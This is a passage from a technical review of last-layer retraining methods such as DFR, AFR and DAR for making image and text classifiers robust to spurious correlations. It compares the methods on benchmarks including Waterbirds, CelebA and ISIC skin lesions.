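The methods also differ in the group labels they need. Group DRO needs one for every training example (162,770 on CelebA), plus labels on a validation set to tune its settings. DFR needs them only on the validation set, which it uses both to fit the head and to choose λ. That set can still be large, as in MultiNLI, where it has 82,462 examples, 40% as many as the training set. In that case, though, a search for negation words can supply the group labels.

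ERM uses no group labels here, but nearly every method designed for this problem uses them on the validation set for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) is therefore a fairer comparison for DFR, because it uses the same labeled validation set to estimate group labels for the training data. SSA did better than DFR on CelebA (89.8%) and MultiNLI (76.6%), worse on Waterbirds (89.0%), and the same on CivilComments.

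DFR takes much less computation than either method. Group DRO has to retrain the whole network for each combination of settings, while DFR computes the representations once and then fits logistic regressions.

### Backgrounds and textures on ImageNet

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and one known shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried last-layer retraining on networks trained on ImageNet, whose shortcuts come from ordinary photographs.

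Kirichenko and colleagues first tested reliance on backgrounds. They used ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes and 45,000 training images, and its companion dataset Mixed-Rand, which pastes each object onto a random background from the same collection. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted three heads: one to the original ImageNet-9 images as a baseline, one to the Mixed-Rand images, and one to equal numbers of both.

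The baseline classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background but only 86% on random backgrounds, so the backgrounds caused some of its errors. Both heads fitted with mixed backgrounds did significantly better on random backgrounds, black backgrounds and paintings, though none of the heads had been trained on paintings. The head fitted to both original and mixed-background images lost little accuracy on the original photographs.

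To measure reliance on the background more directly, they replaced the background of each test image with seven alternatives and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. It did 87.5% of the time for the baseline, 92.4% for the head fitted to mixed backgrounds and 93.1% for the head fitted to both kinds of image.

They also report that on Mixed-Rand images, the baseline predicted the class of the background instead of the object 14.8% of the time, and the two retrained heads did so 11.2% and 11.7% of the time. The baseline's figure and its 86% accuracy on the same images add up to more than 100%, possibly because the 14.8% includes images whose random background happens to match the object's class, which would be about one in nine. In that case, a classifier that ignored backgrounds would score about 11%, and the retrained heads would be close to that.

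The texture experiment shows a limit of the method. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people tend to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A network's shape bias is the share of its decisions on such images that follow the shape. Geirhos and colleagues also made Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which style transfer replaces the original textures, so texture no longer helps to identify the object.

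Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, either on Stylized ImageNet or on a mixture of Stylized and ordinary ImageNet. They compared the resulting models with networks trained in full on the same data.

| What trained on which images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network, ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
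| New head only, Stylized ImageNet | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| New head only, both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network, Stylized ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network, both | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Fitting a new head to the stylized images raised shape bias by 12.6 points, while training the whole network on them raised it by 60. The original representation therefore contained some shape information that its head underused, but apparently much less than a network can learn. Fitting the head to stylized images also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 10.9 points.

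When the training data mixed both kinds of image, however, the network with a new head had most of the shape bias of the fully trained network, and their ImageNet accuracies were almost the same. Texture is still predictive on half the images in the mixture, so training on it does little to reduce a network's reliance on texture. A high shape bias therefore seems to require both data in which texture is useless and changes to the layers below the head.

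Kirichenko and colleagues point to another network from the 2018 work, which was trained on both kinds of image and then on ordinary ImageNet. Its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below that of the standard network, but other tests suggested that it had learned better shape features. They infer that the head largely determines shape bias. This is plausible but uncertain, because the second round of training may have changed the lower layers too.

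### Earlier work on rare classes and rare groups

Researchers had already separated the head from the representation in work on long-tailed data, where a few classes have many examples and most have few. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) asked in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* whether methods that rebalance such data improve the representation or only shift the head's decision boundaries. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) credits them with pioneering the two-stage approach.

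"Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition" (Kang et al., 2020) mainly uses ImageNet-LT, a dataset of 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each. Kang et al. trained a network normally, froze every layer except the last, and then retrained the last layer while drawing all classes equally often. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 44.4% to 49.5%. On classes with fewer than 20 training images it rose from 7.7% to 27.0%, while on classes with more than 100 images it fell from 65.9% to 61.5%. When they retrained lower layers together with the last one, overall accuracy was only 46.3% to 48.9%, depending on how much of the network they retrained and the learning rate.

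Normal sampling in the first stage also gave better representations than balanced sampling. Kang and colleagues concluded that imbalanced data might not be a problem for learning representations. But after they retrained the last layer, the model still did far worse on rare classes than on common ones.

They traced part of the head's bias to the lengths of its weight vectors. After normal training, common classes had longer weight vectors than rare classes, which raised the common classes' scores. Dividing each class's weight vector by a power of its own length, with no retraining, gave 49.4%, almost as much as a new head. Learning one scaling factor per class gave 49.9%.

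This simpler correction doesn't work for shortcuts, because scaling multiplies all of a class's weights by the same number and so can't change the balance between bird and background. In the two-feature classifier from earlier, scaling might turn (1, 2) into (2, 4), which leaves every prediction the same. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried the learned scaling factors, worst-group accuracy was 40.0% on Waterbirds and 35.6% on CelebA, below ERM on both. Refitting the whole head with balanced classes gave 74.5% and 52.9%. Balancing classes doesn't help much either, because 95% of the waterbirds are still on water, so DFR's groups have to account for the shortcut as well as the label.

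Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, applied the idea to groups like those in Waterbirds. They found that in certain settings the bias can be confined to the classification layer. In two-dimensional plots of the representations, the groups formed reasonably distinct clusters. One of their two fixes, which is close to DFR, discards some examples from the dominant groups and then refits the classification layer on frozen representations. Unlike Kirichenko and colleagues, they reused training data for this step.

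Their other repair leaves the head unchanged and sets a separate threshold for positive predictions at each value of the spurious feature. This can work in the two-feature classifier with weights (1, 2), where waterbirds and landbirds score 3 and 1 respectively on water, and −1 and −3 on land. A single threshold of zero misclassifies both minority groups, but thresholds of 2 for water backgrounds and −2 for land backgrounds classify all four groups correctly. The bird affects the score within each background, so the classifier was already using the core feature to some extent. Unlike DFR, this repair requires knowing the background of every new image. Menon and colleagues reported that both repairs were competitive with methods that change how the whole network trains.

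### What a successful repair proves

When retraining succeeds, it proves that a last layer can classify every group well from the frozen representation. On CelebA, for example, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. At least 41 points of the original shortfall therefore came from the original last layer's poor use of the representation. The new score is a lower bound on the worst-group accuracy the representation allows, because a better way of fitting the last layer might find a better rule.

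A poor result from retraining the last layer is much weaker evidence about what the representation contains than a good result. Heads fitted to CelebA representations using held-out data reached 67.7% with equal sampling and 88.3% with DFR. Anyone who had tried only equal sampling might have concluded that the representation lacked usable information about hair color.

The original network's worst-group accuracy is an unreliable guide to which features it has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks with eight combinations of settings, and their worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised all eight to between 88.0% and 93.1%. The network that started at 24.1% reached 88.0%.

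Like the test on grey backgrounds, fixing a network by retraining its last layer doesn't show where its features came from. To find out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on different data before fitting new last layers to held-out data.

| Training of the layers below the head | Waterbirds, ERM head | Waterbirds, new head | CelebA, ERM head | CelebA, new head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
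| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The benchmark only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features evidently came from ImageNet. A network that had never trained on Waterbirds got within about four points of the full result. When a network started from random weights and trained only on the 4,795 Waterbirds images, even a last layer retrained on balanced data did little better than guessing on the worst group. That network failed to learn the features it needed, although researchers use Waterbirds more than any other benchmark to illustrate networks that learn such features but don't use them. The small number of images is the likely cause, as Kirichenko and colleagues suggest.

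CelebA is better evidence that standard training finds the core feature. A network trained from scratch on its 162,770 images reached 85.0% with a new last layer, and training on those images added 15 points to the result from ImageNet features alone.

Kirichenko and colleagues also skipped the biased training set and fine-tuned all layers of the ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced held-out images alone. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, so ordinary training on the biased data accounted for only about four points of DFR's score on each. Held-out data can sometimes help even when it isn't balanced, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines why.

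A retrained last layer with high worst-group accuracy may still rely on the shortcut, and *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) tests whether it does. High worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that ERM's representation is the best available, although Kirichenko and colleagues cite follow-up work by Izmailov and colleagues in which ERM's features were highly competitive with those from group DRO.

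Last-layer retraining tests only the features that reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks can discard important attributes before then. They trained a new classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. So when retraining the last layer fails, the core feature may still be present in an earlier layer, where the original last layer could not have used it.

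## How much of the repair comes from the balanced data

DFR changes two things at once. The new head learns from images the network has never fitted, and those images come in equal groups, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained last layers on held-out data balanced only by class, or not at all, and their results suggested that the fresh images might be enough.

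### A gain without balanced groups

Their held-out data was half of each benchmark's validation set. They balanced the classes by sampling each equally often. On CelebA this gives as many blond as non-blond people, but still about 16 blond women for every blond man.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class-balanced ERM on training and held-out data | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
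| New head, held-out data left unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New head, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| New head, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Retraining on unbalanced data did worse than ERM on every dataset except Waterbirds. Waterbirds differs because its validation set has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. The background does not predict the type of bird in that set, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

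Fitting a new head sometimes helps even when its data has the same group imbalance as the original training data, which is harder to explain. LaBonte and colleagues split the training set at random, trained the network on 95% of it and fitted a new head to the other 5%, balancing classes both times but not groups. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 80.7%, against 60.2% for class-balanced ERM on the whole training set, and on CelebA it was 74.1% against 66.3%. This "free lunch", as they called it, failed on MultiNLI, where accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.4%. They also claim a gain on Waterbirds, but with the 95/5 split the new head scored 72.4% against 72.6% for ERM. The gain, to 77.4%, appears only when they take the best of four ways of splitting the data.

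Refitting the head to data the network had already seen changed accuracy by less than two points on every dataset, so the fresh data seemed to matter. The paper did not establish why.

### Neural collapse and the widest margin

Hill, LaBonte and two colleagues took up the question in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their first hypothesis joined two known effects.

The first is neural collapse. When training continues long enough, the representations of the training examples in each class can shrink towards a single point, the class mean, which the larger group dominates. In the two-feature classifier from earlier, where the first entry encodes the bird and the second the background, the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set would collapse to about (1, 0.9), because 95% of them are on water. The landbirds would collapse to about (−1, −0.9). These points differ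 almost as much in the background entry as in the bird entry, so a head trained to separate them can weight the background almost as heavily as the bird. With weights of (1, 0.9), it gives a new waterbird on land a score of 0.1, barely above the threshold of zero.

The second effect comes from how gradient descent fits a linear classifier. If a line can separate the classes and there is no penalty on the weights, gradient descent slowly approaches the line with the widest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest example. Held-out examples have not collapsed, so the head is fitted to all four combinations of bird and background, and the widest-margin line does not use the background at all. That line depends only on the nearest examples, so it is the same whether the held-out set has one waterbird on land or a thousand, which would explain why the imbalance did so little harm.

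Hill and colleagues then tested both halves of the idea. To measure collapse they used

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. NC₁ approaches zero as the classes collapse. Computing it exactly for the CivilComments model would have taken 425 GiB of memory, so they estimated it by multiplying the matrices with a few random vectors. On all four benchmarks, NC₁ fell during the first few epochs and then levelled off. It had not approached zero after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

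This evidence has a weakness. The measured vectors have 100,352 entries for ResNet-50, 49 times the 2,048 that reach its head. For the language model on CivilComments they have 168,960 entries, 220 times the 768 in the vector for one token. The measurements therefore seem to include activations at every image position and every token, before the network condenses them for the head. Variation between positions could keep NC₁ high even if the representation itself had collapsed.

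The tests of the margin do not share this problem. If a wide margin produced the robustness, groups with wider margins on held-out data should have had higher test accuracy. Over three training runs, the correlation between margin and accuracy was between 0.27 and 0.29 on Waterbirds, between 0.46 and 0.53 on CelebA, and close to zero on CivilComments. The retrained heads were also still far from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. Theory predicts this slow convergence, with the worst-case distance shrinking like log log t / log t after t steps. Up to a constant factor, that is 0.28 after a thousand steps and 0.19 after a million.

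### Varying the balance in both stages

After rejecting their first hypothesis, Hill and colleagues tested a simpler one, that retraining works when the held-out set is better balanced than the training set. They defined the group ratio as the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples, and set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 in each stage. They removed examples to reach each ratio, keeping classes equal and the amount of data in each stage constant. The ERM networks they compared against also trained on the held-out data, so retraining did not benefit from extra data.

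Retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set had the higher ratio, and it did worse when the held-out set had the lower one. A head retrained at a given ratio scored about the same as a whole network trained at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. The correlation between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and retraining, averaged over the ratios, was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.80 on MultiNLI, and about 0.75 on CelebA. The direct comparisons of accuracy are better evidence for the role of balance, because a correlation shows only that the two accuracies rise and fall together.

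MultiNLI also departed from the pattern, with worst-group accuracy falling as the held-out ratio approached 1.0. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier work showing that the best mixture for MultiNLI over-represents the majority groups. Equal groups therefore don't always give the highest worst-group accuracy.

The same account explains most of the apparent gain from retraining. When all four datasets kept their natural proportions and neither stage balanced the classes, retraining was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it. The 2023 experiments had balanced classes by upsampling, which draws examples of the rare class more often. Upsampling can badly damage worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments when the whole network trains on the upsampled data, though it does little harm when only the head does, so the 2023 comparison used a weak baseline. On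 CelebA, a class-balanced new head roughly matched the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM network.

A few results still don't fit. Three combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. LaBonte and colleagues' selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) adjusts the existing head on the held-out examples where the finished network and an earlier checkpoint disagree most. On CelebA it reached 83.9% accuracy, although blond men made up only about 2% of the chosen examples. Picking misclassified examples instead raised that share to about 25%, but accuracy was 83.0%. Group balance in the chosen data can't explain why these scores are so close. Part of the explanation may be that SELF tunes its settings on a validation set with group labels, which also gives it some information about the groups.

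### Balancing groups by the network's own mistakes

If balance does most of the work, a method without group labels has to find the minority examples some other way. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the network's errors. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data. It then runs the remaining 20% through the network and gives each example i the weight

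μᵢ ∝ β exp(−γ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ sets how strongly the weights favor examples the network gets wrong. AFR computes the weights once and normalizes them to sum to one. It then refits the head by minimizing

Σᵢ μᵢ ℓᵢ + λ‖w − w₀‖²

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, w₀ is the original head and λ limits how far the new head w can move from it. At γ = 0 this amounts to class-balanced retraining.

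A network that relies on the shortcut gives the correct class a low probability on examples where the shortcut misleads, so minority examples get larger weights. For example, the two-feature classifier with weights (1, 2) gives the correct class a score of 3 on majority examples and −1 on minority examples. Read as log-odds, these scores are probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27. With γ = 4.4, each minority example gets about exp(4.4 × 0.68) ≈ 20 times the weight of a majority example. If 95% of the examples are in the majority groups, there are 19 majority examples for every minority one, so the majority and minority groups have almost equal total weight.

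On the real Waterbirds data, γ = 4.4 gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight. The two minority groups, about 5% of the images, together received 46% of the weight. With tuned settings, worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, 2.5 points below DFR's.

The weights must come from data the network hasn't fitted, because the weights would be nearly equal on examples it already classifies with a probability near one. Just Train Twice, an earlier method that also upweights mistakes, avoids this problem by stopping the first training run early and then training a second network from scratch, whereas AFR needs only one full run.

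Results on CelebA show the limits of inferring groups from a network's mistakes. AFR reached 82.0% there, while the same kind of retraining with group-balanced weights reached 86%. The first network also does poorly on blond women, who far outnumber blond men, so a γ large enough to upweight the blond men gives the women too much weight. Changing the weighting formula wouldn't help much. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the weights that best balance the groups, using only the first network's predictions and the true labels. It could not balance them, because a hard photograph of a blond woman can get the same prediction as an easy one of a blond man.

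AFR still needs some group labels to choose γ and λ. On Waterbirds, five labelled examples were enough to get nearly all of the improvement, whereas DFR fitted to those five examples did worse than ERM.

### How strongly to weight a rare class

AFR's β weights each class in inverse proportion to its size, which is the usual choice. The rare class's weight therefore exceeds the common class's by the ratio of the common class's frequency to the rare one's. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this ratio is too small when the retraining set is small.

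They model two classes whose representations have d entries and form round Gaussian clouds of equal spread around opposite points. The rare class has frequency π₊ and the common one π₋. The head is fitted to n examples with a squared loss, and the quantity that matters is δ = d/n, the number of entries per example. As d and n grow with δ fixed, the weight on the rare class that equalizes the two error rates is

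ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio. The second vanishes when data is plentiful (δ near zero) or when the classes are equally common. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per entry (δ = 0.2), the usual weight is 4 and the corrected weight is 7. If raising the weight always lowers the error on the rare class and raises it on the common one, as in their simulations, the corrected weight also minimizes the error of whichever class has the higher error.

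The formula holds only for δ < 2π₊, that is, when the rare class has more than d/2 examples. With fewer, the rare class has the higher error rate however large the weight.

The same theory covers discarding examples until the classes are equal in size, as DFR does with groups. This raises the number of entries per example from δ to δ/(2π₊), so it gives higher error than the best weights. On real benchmarks, however, discarding data has often worked better than weighting. On CelebA, it gave Kirichenko and colleagues far better results than sampling groups equally often, and Hill and colleagues also found that it worked best there for DFR. One possible reason is that once a linear head can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent approaches the same widest-margin solution whatever the weights.

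DFR on Waterbirds has about four entries per image (δ near 4), well outside the range of the theory. To apply the formula to real networks, Stromberg and colleagues replaced d with the number of principal directions that account for 99% of the variation in the representations. This number was 3 for CelebA and 2 for a task with airplanes and trucks. With only 20 retraining examples, the corrected weight gave better worst-class accuracy than the usual ratio on both. They acknowledge that this way of counting directions is a heuristic. It could also miss a core feature that varies little compared with the rest of the representation.

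Their model balances classes and contains no spurious feature. They note that the framework allows group weights, but the formula does not give the best weights.

### What balanced data can and cannot add

To judge whether the importance of balanced data counts against the claim that networks learn core features, we need to know how balance can affect a head. In the earlier example, where the bird entry was right 80% of the time, the best weight on the bird is about 1.4 at any group ratio r, while the best weight on the background is ln(1/r). The background therefore outweighs the bird until r reaches 0.25. Above 0.25, the head follows the bird, and more balance doesn't change any predictions because the remaining errors come from the bird entry.

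So the balanced data can change how much the head relies on each feature, but it cannot add a feature that the representation lacks. Successful repairs are therefore still evidence that these representations contain core features, even after the 2025 findings. Retrained heads also performed similarly to whole networks trained at the same ratio, which adds some support. If biased training had badly damaged the representation, the retrained heads should have done worse. On CivilComments they were barely worse, though the underlying language model's pretraining may explain much of that result.

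The findings weaken the idea that refitting the head on fresh data is enough to make a network rely on its core features. The shortcut was a good predictor in ERM's training data, so the original head learned to use it, and a head refitted on equally biased data does the same. Retraining without group balance can also make a representation look worse than it is. On CelebA, the lack of group balance accounts for the 13-point gap between class-balanced and group-balanced retraining.

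LaBonte and colleagues conclude from one result that a head cannot fit the examples the network misclassifies most badly unless the features change. When SELF selected these examples, the adjusted head still got almost none of them right on CivilComments (0.4%) and MultiNLI (0.2%). But SELF selected at most 500 examples, and a linear head with 768 inputs can usually fit that many points exactly, even with random labels. The network had already misclassified these examples, so the near-zero accuracy may only mean that 500 small training steps hardly moved the head.

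## Where retraining the last layer falls short

Retraining the last layer can only reweight the features that the earlier layers pass to it. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that networks trained with ERM learn core features "sufficiently well" for this to be enough. In several later experiments, however, a retrained last layer recovered only part of the lost accuracy, or recovered most of it but still responded to the spurious feature.

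### Absent, lost or mixed

When a new head falls short, the core feature may be absent, with no layer carrying it in usable form. It may be lost, with a middle layer carrying it but later layers discarding it. Or it may be mixed with the shortcut, because the same entries of the representation respond to both, which makes it hard for the head to use one without the other. An absent feature requires more or different training. If the feature is lost, a classifier that reads an earlier layer may be enough.

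Linear probes on every layer can show whether a network lacks the core feature or computes it and then loses it in later layers. The researcher fits each probe to many images in which the shortcut does not predict the label. If a probe on a middle layer scores higher than the one on the last layer, the later layers have lost information. If the probes score low on every layer, the network probably lacks the feature, provided that the same probes do well on a network trained without the shortcut. Without that comparison, the low scores could be due to a hard task.

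A retrained last layer can be fairly accurate even when the representation mixes core and spurious features, so detecting mixing takes more than an accuracy test. One way is to change only the shortcut in an image, for example by swapping the background, and measure how much the retrained classifier's scores change. Varying the amount of balanced data used for retraining also helps, since the last layer can often separate mixed features if it has enough examples.

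### Skin lesions with colored patches

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied DFR to photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Almost half of the benign training images show a colored patch attached to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images in the validation set and 479 in the test set. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM, then fitted a new head to a balanced set of at most 240 validation images.

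| Test accuracy | ERM | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a gain of 21 points on the worst group, which they define as the group on which ERM did worst. By the usual definition, the gain is 13 points, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

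Much of that gain has little to do with patches. On the two groups without patches, retraining raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 81.8%, so the new head mostly moved the boundary between the classes. Balancing the classes would have this effect, since malignant lesions made up only 12% of the training set.

The patched images are harder to interpret. Among them, the benign lesions had real patches and the malignant ones had pasted patches, in both the retraining and test data. The ERM network was almost as accurate on malignant lesions with patches as on those without, though it should have misclassified far more of the patched ones if it treated a patch as strong evidence of a benign lesion. Perhaps the pasted patches did not look real enough to trigger the shortcut. After retraining, the network classified patched images of both classes more accurately than unpatched ones. A head that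 simply used patches as evidence for one class would have gained accuracy on that class and lost it on the other, so the new head may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

Le and colleagues found that DFR had set 96% of the head's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. They take this as a sign that DFR removes irrelevant features, though an ℓ1 penalty produces zeros by design. They also drew class activation maps, which show which image regions contribute to a score. At each position, a map adds up the entries' activations, each multiplied by its weight in the head. After retraining, the maps highlighted the lesion more strongly, but the patch still stood out in two of the three examples.

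Some entries of the representation responded mainly to patches, edges or bare skin, and DFR gave these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third, mixed type responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one, and DFR kept some of these.

The evidence of mixing is suggestive and comes from a few example images. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings on one skin dataset may not extend to others. They leave open whether logistic regression chose the wrong entries or ERM had not learned the lesions well enough.

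### What averaging over positions does

One likely source of mixed entries is the step just before the head. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a set of feature maps, each a small grid of activations that keeps track of where in the image something appeared. Global average pooling then reduces each map to one number:

hⱼ = (1/HW) Σ Aⱼ[row, column]

The head receives hⱼ, the average of the j-th feature map Aⱼ over its height H and width W. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, argue that this averaging mixes core and spurious signals that were still separate in the maps.

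Take a Dominoes image with a digit above a car or truck. Let c be +1 for a truck and −1 for a car, and let s be +1 if the digit is the one that usually appears with trucks and −1 otherwise. Suppose two feature maps each have one position for the top half of the image and one for the bottom.

| | Top | Bottom | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map 1 | 4s | 2c | 2s + c |
| Map 2 | 2s | 2c | s + c |

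Before averaging, the bottom position of either map identifies the truck perfectly. After averaging, the first entry is −1 for a truck with the wrong digit and +1 for a car with the wrong digit, so that entry on its own points to the wrong class. The head can still recover the picture by computing 2(s + c) − (2s + c) = c. But if each average carries independent noise of the same size, this combination has √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much noise as either average, and the head needs enough balanced examples to find the right weights. The harm from mixing depends on how much the proportions of the two signals differ between the entries, and if they are the same, no head can separate the signals.

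To measure mixing, Chew and Wang replace the core part of an image with the core part of another image and record how much the output f changes. They do the same for the spurious part:

E_core(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x with another core part)‖₁
E_spu(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x with another spurious part)‖₁

The core effect percentage (CEP) is the average of E_core / (E_core + E_spu) over all images, times 100. The effects can be measured on the class scores, a single entry of the representation or one position in a feature map. In the two-feature classifier with weights (1, 2), switching the bird changes the score by 2 and switching the background changes it by 4, so CEP is 33%. With weights (2, 0.2), CEP is 91%.

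Chew and Wang trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on a ten-class version of Dominoes in which the digit matched the class of the CIFAR-10 picture 95% of the time. Whole feature maps had CEP values around 50%, but the values at individual positions were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The signals from the digit and the picture were therefore still in separate locations, and averaging over positions combined them. This result is likely on Dominoes because the digit and the picture never share a position.

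They then compared several repairs, each fitted to 1,000 balanced images. Two of them extend DFR, by adding a fully connected layer before the head or by retraining the last convolutional layer as well. Their own method, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), keeps the convolutional layers frozen and replaces the average with a weighted sum:

hⱼ = Σ aⱼ[row, column] · Aⱼ[row, column]

A small attention module computes the weights aⱼ separately for each image, so it can give more weight to the positions that contain the core feature, wherever they are. The researchers train the module together with a new head. The table also gives the share of a GradCAM heatmap that falls on the picture half. The heatmap marks the regions that a prediction depends on.

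| Model | CEP of the prediction | Heatmap share on the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| ERM | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| DFR | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| DFR with an extra layer | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| DFR with the last convolutional layer | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| DAR | 95.2% | 95.8% |

DFR closed a little under half of the gap in CEP between ERM and the network trained without the correlation. The two extensions helped somewhat, though which one helped more depends on the measure. DAR closed nearly all of the gap. When Chew and Wang trained the attention module to predict the digit instead, CEP fell to 6.1%, so the frozen maps contained both signals in usable form.

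The gains in accuracy were smaller. Chew and Wang report average accuracy over all images where the shortcut is misleading. This is usually higher than worst-group accuracy, so their figures are not comparable with those in earlier sections.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | DAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious (dog breeds, background) | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
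| Spuco-Animals (four animal classes, background) | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars (cars, background and nearby objects) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DAR beat DFR by 1.2 to 4.0 points, while DFR beat ERM by 5.4 to 23.4. On every dataset, correcting the original head's poor weighting recovered more accuracy than averaging did. On Dominoes, DAR depended on the digit about as little as a network trained without the correlation, according to CEP, which measures influence but not correctness. DAR still got 21% of the minority images wrong, and most of those errors probably come from poor recognition of the pictures.

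Extra trainable weights don't seem to explain DAR's advantage. On Spuco-Animals, retraining the last convolutional layer changed many more weights than DAR did but gave only a modest gain over DFR. DAR also had no advantage on Colored MNIST, where the color covers the digit itself, so weighting positions cannot separate the two.

### Features from earlier layers

If late layers discard core information, a classifier that also uses earlier layers should do better than DFR. Hameed and colleagues built one by combining DFR with Head2Toe, a method from transfer learning. They concatenated the activations of all layers and fitted a linear classifier to them on balanced data, with a penalty that pushes all of an unhelpful feature's weights towards zero together. They then kept the features with the largest weights and trained a new classifier on those.

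| Worst-group accuracy | DFR | Features from all layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (medical images) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The gains are not strong evidence of lost information. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% on CelebA with ordinary DFR, so the improvement there is about as large as the difference between two implementations of the same method. On HAM10000, the gain was 2.4 points, while the reported spread of the results was 2.6 points for DFR and 1.8 for the new method. Most of the selected features also came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more of them came from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there.

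Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested this more directly by fitting a linear probe to each layer of frozen networks and comparing the best earlier layer with the last. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used the ERM networks that Kirichenko and colleagues released. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several shortcuts.

| Worst-group accuracy | Last layer, balanced data | Best earlier layer, balanced data | Last layer, biased training data | Best earlier layer, biased training data |
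| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 93.0% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 88.6% | 89.7% | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 76.4% | 79.6% | 20.8% | 46.0% |

With all the balanced data, earlier layers had almost no advantage over the last layer on Waterbirds, about one point on CelebA and three on MultiCelebA, so the last layer had lost little that a linear classifier could use. With 3% of the balanced data or less, the advantage rose to 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. The probe needed more examples to extract the core feature from the last layer.

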